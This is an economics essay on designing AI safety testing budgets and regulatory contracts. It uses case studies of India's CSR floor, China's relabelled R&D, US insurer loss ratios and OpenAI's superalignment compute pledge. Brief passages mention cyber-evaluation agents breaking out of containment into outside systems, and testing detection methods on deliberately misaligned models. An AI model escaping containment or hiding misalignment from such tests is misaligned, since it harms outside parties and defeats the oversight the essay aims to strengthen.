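High spenders might have drifted back towards the average anyway. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this by looking at companies that started between 1 and 2 percent, above the median of 1 percent but below the floor. These companies raised their spending by about 0.4 percentage points, moving towards the 2 percent floor rather than back towards the median. The sample is still tiny, and it has no comparison group because the rule covered every large company.

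One explanation they offer is that generous companies had been spending more to earn a good reputation. If a good company spends 4 percent and a bad one spends nothing, the public can tell them apart. Once the bad one has to spend 2 percent, the good one might need to spend 8 percent to stand out as clearly, and may decide it isn't worth the money. Or companies may have taken the number in the law as the right amount to spend.

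Both explanations could apply to AI developers, some of which advertise their caution. The frontier industry is also much smaller, so cuts by one or two leaders could outweigh the increases elsewhere. A regulator could forbid developers to spend less than they did before, but a developer that expected such a rule would have a reason to keep its spending low beforehand.

India's rule let companies explain a shortfall instead of spending the full 2 percent. Of 53 large companies with usable data, about a third spent 2 percent or more, and nearly all the others gave an explanation, often a thin one. A strict minimum would probably do more to raise spending among the companies that spend least, but it might not stop the highest spenders from cutting back.

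India also had trouble deciding which projects counted towards the 2 percent. *Focus on Private Sector* (2015), a column on the news site SciDev.Net, warned that companies might drop existing projects that did not count because they also benefited the business. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also benefits the developer's business. Counting it towards a testing budget would give developers credit for work they would do anyway, but excluding it would give them a reason to move staff to work that counts.

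### Floors on companies that build on a model

Many AI products come from companies that adapt someone else's model. A regulator might put the safety duty on these companies because they know how customers will use the product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can reduce safety. In their analysis, a developer brings a general-purpose model to some level of safety and performance, a specialist then improves it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue.

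Laufer and colleagues consider a simple case that involves only safety. Revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue evenly and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer can cut its contribution to zero, because the specialist still earns slightly more by doing all the work than by leaving the market. The specialist adds 0.24 more than before and the developer adds 0.25 less, so the product is less safe than without the rule. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing. With an even split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, but a floor of 0.5 or more cannot make the product less safe.

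Regulating both companies works better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies would not reach this outcome on their own, because once the developer had paid for its half, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised.

The proofs assume that costs rise with the square of the safety and performance each company adds, and most of the analysis considers a single specialist with no competitors. A weak floor also backfires only if the market already rewards some safety. If the victims are outsiders and developers would do almost nothing unprompted, a weak floor has little safety work to displace. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law or identify which legal instrument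 policymakers should use.

This model sets a minimum safety level, and a minimum level of spending would work differently. If the specialist had to spend a fixed amount regardless of the safety level it received, the developer could not rely on it to fill a gap, and in the simple case the developer would still add 0.25. A flat budget for specialists therefore avoids this problem, provided they spend the money well. Rules that apply only to the general-purpose developer also avoid it.

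### When testing causes the harm

A testing budget also pays for tests that can do damage. A cyber evaluation, for example, measures how well AI agents can attack computer systems. If a developer runs one with a thousand agents and the barrier between the test and the internet fails, the agents could break into the systems of a company that had no part in the test.

A plain spending floor would count the cost of that evaluation as compliance. It might also encourage bigger ones, since a test with a thousand agents uses more computing power than a test with ten, and a developer short of its quota at the end of the year would need something expensive to run. The regulator could refuse to count any cyber test that lacks approved containment, and could count the cost of the containment towards the budget. But tighter containment can make a test less accurate, because an agent without realistic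 tools or network access may look less capable than it is. The regulator would have to settle these rules before setting a high floor, because otherwise developers could spend the extra money first on more dangerous tests.

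## Checking what the testing budget bought

At the end of the year, a developer with a flat testing budget reports spending the required amount. The regulator has to find out how much of that money paid for work that could make a system safer. The total can mislead because the developer may have relabelled other spending as testing, run useless tests or included costs shared with other work.

*Relabelling* is reporting existing or unrelated spending as safety spending. A developer with 40 engineers who fix product bugs might rename them the safety and reliability team and report their salaries. An auditor can see signs of this in the accounts if safety spending rises while a neighboring category falls by about as much, leaving total spending almost unchanged.

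A developer can also spend new money on tests that reveal nothing new. For example, it could take an old test that all its models pass and run it on ten times as many machines. An accountant would find nothing wrong, because the invoices are genuine and no other spending category shrinks. The signs appear later, when the results match what the staff expected and nobody changes a model or delays a release. But safe models also pass tests, so the auditor has to ask whether a model could have failed this one.

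Costs shared between safety and commercial work are hard to check because a developer can overstate its safety spending without lying. Suppose a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, costs $10 million. It finds 40 faults that annoy customers and 10 that would help a criminal. The developer could book $10 million, $2 million or nothing as safety spending, and defend any of these figures. The same problem arises with engineers and computing clusters that serve both purposes. One warning sign is a jump in the share booked to safety in the year the rule begins, while the same people do the same work.

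### What relabelling and waste cost in the example

In the example with two developers, the best flat budget was $52.5 million per developer, and the average net gain was also $52.5 million. Suppose both developers relabel product work to cover half the budget, so that each really spends $26.2 million on safety. The low-cost developer then reaches a safety level of 7.2 instead of 10.2, and the high-cost developer reaches 5.1 instead of 7.2. That safety is worth $74.2 million on average, so subtracting the $26.2 million of real spending leaves an average net gain of about $48.0 million.

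If both developers spend the full 52.5 but half of it goes to useless tests, the public gets the same safety, worth 74.2, at a cost of 52.5. The net gain falls to about 21.7.

The difference of 26.2 is the money spent on useless tests, which take up engineers and machines that could have done something else. Relabelling product work as safety work uses no new resources, because the product work would have happened anyway.

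| Share of the budget that buys no safety | Net gain if it is relabelled | Net gain if it is wasted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 24.2 percent | 51.6 | 38.9 |
| 50 percent | 48.0 | 21.7 |

Relabelling looks fairly harmless here partly because 52.5 is the best possible budget. The last few dollars of that budget buy safety worth barely more than they cost, so society loses little if they aren't spent on testing. If the regulator had set a budget of only 20, relabelling half of it would reduce the gain from 44.8 to 35.8, twice the loss at 52.5. Relabelling also misleads the regulator about how safe the developers are.

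Developers would generally rather relabel than waste money, because relabelling half the budget saves each of them 26.2 and useless tests save nothing. If a regulator checks only the accounts and its auditors stop the relabelling, developers have to spend the full 52.5, but they could spend the extra money on whatever tests are least trouble. In the worst case, stopping the relabelling would reduce the net gain from 48.0 to 21.7.

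### Relabelled research in China

The 24.2 percent share in the table comes from a Chinese tax program called InnoCom. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied how manufacturers responded to it. After a 2008 reform, qualifying companies paid 15 percent corporate income tax instead of 25 percent. To qualify, a company had to spend at least 6 percent of its sales on R&D if it was small, 4 percent if it was medium-sized and 3 percent if it was large, and meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates.

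Chen and colleagues used tax records for 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 companies a year. Many companies reported R&D spending just above the threshold for their own size, with no cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies began to cluster at 3 percent only after the reform ended their separate tax breaks. The companies were therefore almost certainly responding to the tax cut.

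Some of the extra R&D was other spending relabeled as R&D. Chinese accounting rules put R&D under administrative expenses, alongside items such as office equipment and business travel, so a company can easily report those costs as R&D. Other administrative expenses fell abruptly at the threshold. For large companies the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

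To estimate how much R&D was relabelled, Chen and colleagues fitted a model of companies' choices to the data for large companies. In the model, relabelling accounts for 24.2 percent of reported R&D on average. The share is 4.3 percent for a company at the tenth percentile and 42.3 percent for one at the ninetieth. But the program also led the median participating company to raise its actual R&D by 16.4 percent.

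The drop in administrative expenses has more innocent explanations too. Companies may have moved resources into research, or started to record research they had previously undercounted. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the estimates assuming that a quarter of the drop was genuine, and most of the results barely changed.

AI developers might relabel more than this, because a test for dangerous capabilities may do little for their sales, whereas research can raise a manufacturer's productivity, which gives the manufacturer some reason to do it properly. But a regulator would have only a few large developers to watch, and Chen and colleagues find that relabelling becomes riskier for each company when auditors concentrate on fewer of them. A program with a threshold can therefore work better than a tax credit open to everyone when relabelling is common, even though the credit would be better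 if nobody relabelled.

### Raising the budget to compensate

A regulator that knew how much developers relabelled could require a larger budget. If every developer relabels half its budget, the regulator can set the budget at 105. Each developer then actually spends 52.5 on testing, and the net gain returns to 52.5. This works only if the share stays at half when the budget doubles. In the Chinese model, companies relabelled a larger share when the tax cut became more generous, so the share depends on what they can gain by relabelling.

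The remedy works less well when only some developers relabel. Suppose half of them relabel half their budget, the rest are honest, and honesty is unrelated to cost type. With the original budget of 52.5, the net gain averages 50.2. Raising the budget to 105 corrects for the relabellers but makes the honest developers spend twice as much as they should, and the average falls to 48.0. The best single budget is about 68, which yields an average of 51.0.

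A budget of 68 also penalizes honesty, because it costs an honest developer 68 and a relabeller only 34. If both valued permission to deploy at 60, the honest developer would leave the market and the relabeller would stay.

It also matters which developers relabel. In the Chinese model, companies that found research harder to expand relabelled a larger share of it. This pattern could even help in our example. Suppose the budget is 72 and only the high-cost developer relabels, moving half of its budget to other work. The low-cost developer then really spends 72 on testing and the high-cost developer 36, which are the efficient amounts, and the net gain is 54. If the low-cost developer relabels half instead, the net gain is 47.8. Both developers report 72 in either case, so the regulator cannot tell from the reported totals which one relabelled.

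### Why a spending rule does not reward good tests

Two $5 million tests count equally towards a budget, even if only one of them could uncover a serious flaw. That test may cost the developer far more, because finding a serious flaw can delay a release.

The rule also discourages thrift. If an engineer finds a way to run the same test for half the price, a developer that is only just meeting its budget saves nothing, because it has to spend the difference on something else that counts toward the budget.

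American health insurers have faced a similar rule since 2011. The Affordable Care Act requires them to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical claims for individual and small-group plans, and 85 percent for large-group plans, or refund the difference to customers. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums for individual plans and pays $79 in claims must refund $1. If it paid for work that cut claims from $80 to $79, its customers got the savings.

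*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) examined how insurers responded to the new minimum ratio of claims to premiums. It compared insurers whose average ratio from 2006 to 2010 was below the minimum with insurers that were already above it or exempt, and followed both groups from 2005 to 2013. The main analysis covers 184 insurers in the individual market.

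The insurers below the minimum raised their ratios by 7.3 percentage points, close to their average shortfall of about 8 points. They did so mostly by paying out more in claims. Their claims per customer were 6.8 percent higher than earlier trends and the comparison group would predict, and the effect grew from about 5 percent in 2011 to about 11 percent in 2013. The rule was meant to reduce premiums, but the estimated fall of 2.5 percent was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A second method, which accounted for how far each insurer was below the minimum, found that premiums fell at first, but the effect faded.

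Relabelling does not explain the increase in claims. Insurers could count some spending on quality improvement as claims, but this came to only about 1 percent of premiums. Other parts of the health reform could have affected the two groups differently, for example by bringing in sicker customers. Cicala and colleagues consider this unlikely. Even if enrollment had risen by 20 percent, near the top of the plausible range, the new customers would have had to cost 42 percent more than existing ones to account for the higher claims.

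The insurers spent real money to comply, but it is unclear what the money bought. Cicala and colleagues think the likely explanation is a mix of more generous coverage and weaker efforts to control costs, such as bargaining less hard with hospitals. They cannot separate the two with their data, so they make no claim about whether the rule was good for society overall. But the agency that administers the rule regularly cites the higher ratios and the refunds as evidence of the rule's success. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by treating an increase in reported safety spending as an increase in safety.

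### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Even a simple-sounding promise can be hard to check. One example is OpenAI's four-year pledge of 20 percent of its "secured" computing power, made in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which also announced a new team to lead research on controlling superintelligent AI.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that about six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised amount. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. They routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes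 been "struggling for compute".

The team later reportedly received only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation. This figure is unaudited and covers one team rather than all of OpenAI's safety work. Because old chips do less work per hour than new ones, 2 percent of the chips could provide well under 2 percent of the computing power.

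An allocation of 1 or 2 percent did not necessarily break the promise of 20 percent, because the pledge did not say when OpenAI would provide the computing power. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, a tiny allocation in the first year was consistent with the pledge, and nobody could prove a breach before the four years end in July 2027.

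The amount was also uncertain. "Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or it could include chips ordered but not yet received. The announcement gave no figure for the total, so an outsider could not calculate 20 percent of it.

The announcement also didn't make clear who was supposed to receive the computing power. It described the new team as the company's main bet but expected "many teams to contribute". OpenAI could therefore argue that work elsewhere in the company counted, even though the announcement was mostly about the new team.

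The wording then became looser. In Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), senators asked whether the company would honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources to research on AI safety". The letter left out "to date", which had fixed the amount, and referred to safety in general instead of the control of superintelligent AI. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. For a growing company, that is a larger promise than the original, but "safety-related research" could include a good deal of product work.

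### How to audit a testing budget

The regulator should settle the definitions before the year begins. For computing power, it has to specify the unit, the total the percentage applies to, the dates, and which teams' work counts. A sensible unit would adjust for the age of the chips. The rule should also set quarterly deadlines, so that a developer cannot promise to do all its testing at the end of the year.

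Shared costs need their own rule. Ideally, it would count only work that the developer would not have done without the budget, because only that work adds to safety, but nobody can observe what the developer would have done otherwise. A cruder rule would set a fixed share for each type of work, such as half the cost of general red-teaming, and apply it to every developer for several years. The fixed share would be wrong in individual cases, but a developer could not raise its total by changing how it divides the costs. The developer could still move work into categories with a higher share, so the auditor would need to check the categories too.

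The auditor can then apply these definitions to the two years before the rule began and compare the results with the current year. The Chinese study shows why the auditor should look at neighboring spending categories as well as the safety total. If safety spending rose by $30 million and product engineering fell by $28 million, the developer may have relabelled product work as safety work, or it may have moved engineers from product work to safety work, which is what the regulator wanted.

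Time records help distinguish these cases. Engineers should record their work every week, because estimates written at the end of the year will tend to match whatever total the developer needs. The auditor can pick some of the engineers who supposedly moved to safety, compare their timesheets with the code and reports they produced, and ask how their work changed. Small exaggerations will be the hardest to catch. Chen and colleagues estimate that companies can overstate their R&D a little at low cost, but that the cost rises quickly with larger overstatements. An auditor with limited time should probably accept some padding and concentrate on large transfers.

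Computing logs are harder to rewrite than timesheets, and can show who ran each job, when, and on which chips. If the developer rents its machines, the auditor can compare the logs with the cloud provider's invoices. Chinese tax officials similarly held records of transactions between companies, which made it difficult to invent expenses outright. A developer that owns its data centers has no such invoices, so the auditor would need direct access to the systems that schedule jobs. The auditor should also ask for the computing requests that managers turned down, because at OpenAI the refusals revealed more about the safety team's position than the published percentage did.

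To judge the tests themselves, the auditor needs technical evaluators to examine a random sample weighted toward the expensive ones. For each test, they would ask what the staff expected to find, what result would have changed the decision to release the model, and what the developer did after seeing the result. They would also repeat a few of the tests.

Evaluators can check whether a test can detect a fault by running it on a model known to have one. OpenAI's 2023 announcement included a plan to train misaligned models deliberately and confirm that its techniques detected the worst problems. A clean result for the real model is weak evidence of safety if the test also gives a clean result for a model trained to misbehave.

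A small sample can catch a developer that wastes a lot of money. If one test in five is useless and the evaluators pick ten from a long list, they have about an 11 percent chance of missing all the useless ones. If only one in twenty is useless, that chance rises to about 60 percent, but less money is wasted.

The auditor should deduct the cost of useless tests from the developer's total and require it to spend that money again. Useless tests would then cost more on average than useful ones, giving the developer a reason to choose useful tests, which the spending rule alone does not provide. The auditor should judge each test by what the developer knew when planning it. A careful search for a dangerous ability is worth paying for even if the ability turns out not to exist. If auditors refused to count such searches, developers would stick to tests that they already knew would find something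 small.

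## Building a menu that reveals developers' costs

The regulator can't learn a developer's cost type even from a good audit, but it can offer a *screening menu*, a set of contracts designed so that each type prefers the one meant for it. Developers reveal their costs by which contract they choose, so the regulator doesn't have to believe what they say about themselves.

Such a menu usually rewards the safety level q rather than spending. It works only if the regulator can measure q and prove the figure in court, and test scores may not be enough to do that.

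### The four conditions

In the example with two developers, a contract sets a safety level q and a payment t. The contract meant for the low-cost developer is (q₁, t₁), and the one meant for the high-cost developer is (q₂, t₂). As before, t is negative when the developer pays the regulator, π is the profit from deployment, and reaching q costs the low-cost developer q²/2 and the high-cost developer q².

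*Incentive compatibility* means that no developer gains by choosing the contract meant for the other type. Together with the participation constraints, this gives four conditions:

- The low-cost developer prefers its own contract: t₁ − q₁²/2 ≥ t₂ − q₂²/2
- The high-cost developer prefers its own contract: t₂ − q₂² ≥ t₁ − q₁²
- The low-cost developer stays in the market: π + t₁ − q₁²/2 ≥ 0
- The high-cost developer stays in the market: π + t₂ − q₂² ≥ 0

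Adding the two incentive conditions cancels the payments and leaves q₁ ≥ q₂, so no menu can get more safety from the high-cost developer than from the low-cost one. This limit doesn't hurt the regulator, who wants more safety where it is cheaper.

Usually only two of the four conditions matter. The regulator has to keep the low-cost developer from pretending to have high costs, and keep the high-cost developer from leaving. If the high-cost developer is willing to stay, the low-cost one must be too, since it could take the same contract and do the work for half the cost. And the high-cost developer is rarely tempted by a contract that demands a lot of safety.

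Suppose the regulator wants to pay as little as possible for given safety levels. It lowers t₂ until the high-cost developer is just willing to stay, and then lowers t₁ until the low-cost developer is just willing to choose honestly. Economists say that these two conditions *bind*, meaning that they hold with equality. The payments are then:

- t₂ = q₂² − π
- t₁ = q₁²/2 + q₂²/2 − π

The low-cost developer would have stayed for a payment of q₁²/2 − π, so it gets q₂²/2 more than it needs. This excess is its *information rent*, the profit it keeps because it could pose as a high-cost developer.

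The low-cost developer's rent depends on the high-cost developer's target, q₂, not on its own. If q₂ is 6, the rent is 18, and if q₂ is 4, the rent is 8. A regulator that wants to pay the low-cost developer less therefore has to accept less safety from the high-cost one. Most of the theory of screening is about how much safety to give up to reduce the rent.

A theorem called the revelation principle implies that the regulator cannot do better with a longer menu or several rounds of negotiation if it keeps its promises. For each type, the regulator can write a contract specifying what that type would end up doing under the complicated scheme and offer it directly, so two types need at most two contracts.

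Screening requires payments. If t₁ and t₂ are both zero, the low-cost developer picks whichever contract has the lower q, so the incentive conditions hold only if q₁ = q₂, which is a flat standard. Amador and Bagwell similarly find that when a regulator can't pay or tax a monopolist that sets prices, the best policy under certain conditions is a single price cap. Faster permission to deploy might work in place of cash, if the regulator could grant it without adding risk.

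### A charge that balances on average

The simplest way to build a menu is to put a price on safety. A *graded charge* does this with a fee for each unit of measured safety below a baseline and a rebate for each unit above it. Suppose the regulator sets the baseline at 9 units and the price at 12 per unit, which is the value of a unit of safety to society.

Each developer now gains 12 from one more unit of safety, either as a larger rebate or as a smaller fee. It keeps improving its system until the next unit would cost 12. The low-cost developer stops at q = 12, three units above the baseline, and receives 36. The high-cost developer stops at q = 6, three units below the baseline, and pays 36.

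The table gives each developer's total burden, which is its safety cost plus any fee or minus any rebate.

| | Reach 12 and receive 36 | Reach 6 and pay 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost developer | 72 − 36 = 36 | 18 + 36 = 54 |
| High-cost developer | 144 − 36 = 108 | 36 + 36 = 72 |

Neither developer gains by choosing the option meant for the other. The low-cost developer bears a cost of 36 if it chooses its own option and 54 if it chooses the other. For the high-cost developer, the figures are 72 and 108. Both reach the efficient safety level, so the average net gain is 54, the same as if the regulator had known θ.

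The regulator doesn't need to know the possible values of θ to get this result. A developer with θ = 1.5, whom the regulator hadn't anticipated, would choose q = 8, which is efficient for that developer. The regulator does need to know that a unit of safety is worth 12, but it would also need to know this to set a good flat standard.

Fees and rebates cancel out only on average. If a regulator has two developers and each is equally likely to be either type, there is a one-in-four chance that both have low costs and the regulator owes 72, and the same chance that both have high costs and it collects 72. It would need a reserve to cover years when rebates exceed fees. If it has the odds wrong, fees and rebates no longer balance even on average, but developers still choose the right safety levels. If 80 percent of developers had high costs, for instance, the regulator would collect about 21.6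 per developer on average.

Moving the baseline changes only who pays, as long as every developer stays in the market. With a baseline of zero, the regulator would pay the developers 144 and 72, and they would still choose 12 and 6.

The charge's weak point is that it is harder on the high-cost developer than the best flat standard or the best flat budget. That developer will leave unless deployment is worth at least 72 to it, compared with 64 under the standard and about 52.5 under the budget. Whether losing that developer is bad depends on why its costs are high. Society may be better off without a developer that is careless by design, but a newcomer that hasn't yet built its testing tools could be worth keeping.

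A regulator that knows the two possible values of θ can reduce the high-cost developer's burden without reducing the net gain. Under the charge, the low-cost developer bears 36 less than the high-cost developer, but a gap of 18 is enough to keep it from posing as high-cost. The regulator could therefore offer two contracts: reach 12 and receive 27, or reach 6 and pay 27. The low-cost developer bears 45 under either contract, so a slightly larger rebate would make it prefer the first. The high-cost developer bears 63 under the second contract, compared with 72 under the charge. The payments still balance on average, and the net gain is still 54.

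If deployment is worth only 60, the high-cost developer would leave under that menu, as it would under the best flat standard. The regulator can keep it by lowering the high-cost target from 6 to about 5.66 and raising both payments from 27 to 28. The high-cost developer's burden is then exactly 60, and the low-cost developer bears 44 whichever contract it picks. The average net gain falls by less than 0.1, to about 53.9.

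### When the state pays

Some developers, such as a university group that releases its models for free, may earn too little from deployment to cover safety work, and a government may want to pay for it. Suppose π is zero, so the regulator has to cover each developer's full cost from taxes.

Taxes have side effects. They discourage work and investment, so raising a dollar costs society more than a dollar. The extra loss is the *cost of public funds*, written λ. In the example λ is 0.3, so each dollar the regulator pays out costs society an additional 30 cents. (The dollar itself isn't lost, because the developer has it.)

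The net gain from a developer is now 12q − θq²/2 − 0.3t. Putting in the payments derived above, with π at zero, gives:

- Low-cost developer: 12q₁ − 1.3(q₁²/2) − 0.3(q₂²/2)
- High-cost developer: 12q₂ − 1.3q₂²

The last term in the first line is the tax cost of the information rent. The regulator chooses q₁ so that the next unit's cost, including the cost of raising the money, equals its value, which gives 1.3q₁ = 12, or q₁ ≈ 9.2.

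The regulator has to count an extra cost when setting q₂. One more unit from the high-cost developer costs 2.6q₂ directly. It also raises the low-cost developer's rent by q₂, which costs 0.3q₂ in lost welfare. The two types are equally likely, so the regulator gives both costs the same weight and sets 2.9q₂ = 12, which gives q₂ ≈ 4.1.

| | Low-cost developer | High-cost developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level | 9.2 | 4.1 |
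| Cost of the safety work | 42.6 | 17.1 |
| Information rent | 8.6 | 0 |
| Payment from the regulator | 51.2 | 17.1 |
| Net gain to society | 52.8 | 27.4 |

The average net gain is about 40.1. If the low-cost developer took the high-cost developer's contract, it would receive 17.1 for work that costs it 8.6, which leaves the same profit of 8.6 as its own contract. The high-cost developer would lose about 34 if it took the low-cost developer's contract, which pays 51.2.

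Most of the fall in net gain from 54 to 40.1 comes from the need to raise taxes. A regulator that knew θ but still had to raise taxes would set targets of 9.2 and 4.6, for a net gain of 41.5. Not knowing θ lowers the net gain by only about 1.4 more.

Reducing the high-cost developer's target from 4.6 to 4.1 adds only 0.2 to the net gain here, although it is the most famous part of the theory. If the regulator left the target at 4.6 and paid the larger rent of 10.7, the net gain would still be about 39.9. The reduction is also hard to defend in public, because the regulator knowingly accepts a less safe system from one developer so that it can pay another one less. I would expect few regulators to think a gain of 0.2 was worth this if most of the danger came from the least safe developer.

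The reduction matters more when low-cost developers are common, because the regulator pays the rent more often. If nine in ten developers have low costs, the best target for the tenth falls to about 2.3.

The regulator in Baron and Myerson's model weighs consumers' gains against the firm's profit. If it gives profit less weight, it has a reason to cut information rent even when raising money through taxes is free.

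A publicly funded flat standard does much worse than the menu. To keep the high-cost developer in the market, the regulator has to pay both developers q², and the low-cost one keeps half of that as profit. The average net gain is 12q − 0.75q² − 0.3q². It peaks at about 34.3, when q is about 5.7 and the regulator pays each developer about 32.7.

The graded charge also becomes less attractive when the state pays. If the price stays at 12, the regulator has to lower the baseline to 3 to keep the high-cost developer in the market. It then pays 108 to the low-cost developer and 36 to the high-cost one, and the net gain is 32.4, lower than even the flat standard's. Cutting the price to about 8.6 and adjusting the baseline raises the net gain to 38.6, so a well-chosen single price still achieves most of what the menu does.

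### Comparing like with like

The menu's 40.1 and the best flat standard's 48 are not directly comparable, because the 48 is calculated with developers paying for the safety work out of their own profits and the 40.1 with taxpayers paying for it. The gap therefore doesn't show that menus are a bad idea. A fair comparison would use the same source of money for both.

| Average net gain | Developers pay | State pays, λ = 0.3 |
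|---|---|---|
| Best flat standard | 48 | 34.3 |
| Best flat budget, all of it well spent | 52.5 | 40.4 |
| Best menu | 54 | 40.1 |
| Regulator knows θ | 54 | 41.5 |

The menu beats the flat standard by about 6 in both columns. Changing who pays makes a difference of about 12 to 14, more than any difference between the schemes.

The "developers pay" column also depends on deployment being profitable enough for every developer to stay. If it isn't, the regulator may have to either spend public money or lose the high-cost developers.

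When the state pays, the flat budget slightly beats the menu. The regulator refunds each developer about 31 and pays nothing more, so no developer collects an information rent. But this result assumes that every refunded dollar goes to useful safety work. If developers waste just 1 percent of the money, the flat budget's net gain drops to 39.9, below the menu's. Developers have little reason to keep waste that low when the government reimburses their spending.

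### Sharing the cost

A regulator that could see both q and the true cost of reaching it could work out θ, so it wouldn't need to pay any rent. But a developer's bill also depends on how hard the developer tried to keep it down, which the regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model can't see.

Their menu therefore varies the share of costs that the regulator refunds. Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018), a briefing from an economics consultancy, describes the version with two types of company. Low-cost companies choose a fixed price, which would put a high-cost company at a loss. High-cost companies choose a contract based on actual costs, which leaves no profit but lets them make less effort. British utility regulators have used menus based on a version with many types.

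This approach suits a regulator that is buying a specified piece of work, such as a particular set of tests on a particular model.

A small example, separate from the one with two developers, shows how the contracts work. Suppose a government wants a developer to run a specified set of tests. If the developer made no effort to save money, the tests would cost between $10 million and $20 million, with every figure in that range equally likely. Only the developer knows this figure. Cutting the bill by $y million takes effort that the developer would pay $y²/8 million to avoid. The net saving is largest when the cut is $4 million, which takes $2 million worth of effort and so saves $2 million overall.

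If the government refunds the whole bill, the developer cuts nothing and the average bill is 15. Suppose the government also offers a fixed price of 10. A developer with a starting cost of 11 can cut its bill to 7 through effort worth 2, which leaves a profit of 1. A developer with a starting cost of 12 just breaks even. Developers with higher starting costs choose the refund.

The best possible menu is more finely graded. A developer cuts its cost by 4 if it starts at 10, by 3 if it starts at 11, by 2 if it starts at 12, and by nothing if it starts at 14 or above. To induce these cuts, the government pays a suitable lump sum at each point and refunds none of the cost at 10, the bottom of the range, 25 percent at 11, 50 percent at 12, and all of it from 14 upwards. To get more effort from a developer in the middle, the government would have to let it keep more of its savings. Every developer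 with a lower starting cost could then claim the same terms and profit without trying any harder.

### How much two contracts can achieve

A menu with a different refund for every starting cost would be difficult to write into law, so economists have asked how much a simpler one would lose. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation*, proved that a menu with two items, a fixed price and a full refund, captures at least three-quarters of what the best possible menu gains over offering only a full refund.

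The proof assumes that the buyer wants a single item and sees only its final cost. It also assumes that the supplier knows its starting cost before it chooses a contract, that all starting costs within the range are equally likely, and that the burden of effort rises with the square of the saving, as in the example.

A simple menu can achieve three-quarters of the best menu's gain and still save very little money. In the testing example, offering the fixed price of 10 alongside a full refund saves the government an average of $0.20 million on a $15 million bill, while the best possible menu saves $0.27 million. A government that knew the starting cost could save $2 million every time, so both menus achieve less than 15% of the possible saving.

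The menus do so badly here because the range of costs is wide compared with how much developers can save through effort. If starting costs ranged only from $10 million to $10.8 million, the government could offer everyone a fixed price of $8.8 million and save $1.6 million on average, about 98 percent of what the best possible menu would save. The government therefore gains far more by narrowing its estimate of costs beforehand than by refining its menu.

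The result also depends heavily on all costs being equally likely. In *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, Chu and Sappington (2007) studied cases where high costs are more common. They also tried a different pair of contracts, keeping the full refund but replacing the fixed price with a lump sum plus a fixed share of costs. The table gives the share of the best possible gain that each pair captures when the range of costs is wide.

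| Chance that the starting cost is in the lower half of the range | Fixed price or full refund | Shared cost or full refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 75 percent | 89 percent |
| 1 in 4 | 50 percent | 84 percent |
| 1 in 16 | 19 percent | 80 percent |

A fixed price does badly when most suppliers are expensive, because it has to be high to attract any of them, and the few cheap suppliers then make large profits. Sharing costs leads more suppliers to save a moderate amount. Chu and Sappington prove that it always captures more than 73 percent of the best possible gain in the family of cost distributions they study. In the testing example, the best cost-sharing arrangement pays about $7.6 million plus a third of the bill, and saves $0.24 million on average.

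Nobody knows how AI developers' costs are distributed, but one or two companies may have found cheap ways to test their models while the rest have not. That would be close to the bottom row, and a government buying tests would then do better to share costs than to offer a fixed price.

The simple pair does better when the buyer lacks some other kinds of information. Sappington's *Contracting with Private Knowledge of Production Capacity* considers a supplier that also hides how much it can produce. In Rogerson's setting, the fixed price and the refund give the supplier no reason to exaggerate its capacity, and they still secure at least 75 percent of the surplus. Garrett's *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement* (2014) considers a buyer that doesn't know how burdensome effort is for the supplier. The same pair minimizes the buyer's worst-case expected payment.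 Some other schemes do equally well in the worst case, but any that costs the buyer less in some cases costs it more in others.

A regulator could also reasonably offer no choice at all. Brown and Sappington (2018), in *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies*, modelled electricity distributors that manage local energy projects, and found that letting them choose between cost-sharing policies typically adds very little to a single good one. The example with two developers gives a similar result, with a single price of 8.6 achieving 38.6, compared with 40.1 for the menu.

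### What the regulator has to know

All the menus that reward safety require the regulator to be able to verify q. If developers and the regulator disagree about whether a model reached 9 or 12, a rebate of 36 under the graded charge is in dispute. The cost-sharing contracts avoid measuring q, but they assume that the regulator can specify the work and confirm that the developer did it properly.

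The regulator also needs to know the odds of each type, to balance the fees and rebates or to decide how much rent to pay. Getting the odds wrong often reduces the net gain fairly little. Suppose the state pays, and the regulator designs the menu for equal odds when in fact nine developers in ten have low costs. Both contracts still attract the right developers, and the average net gain is about 50.3, compared with 51.2 for a menu designed for the true odds.

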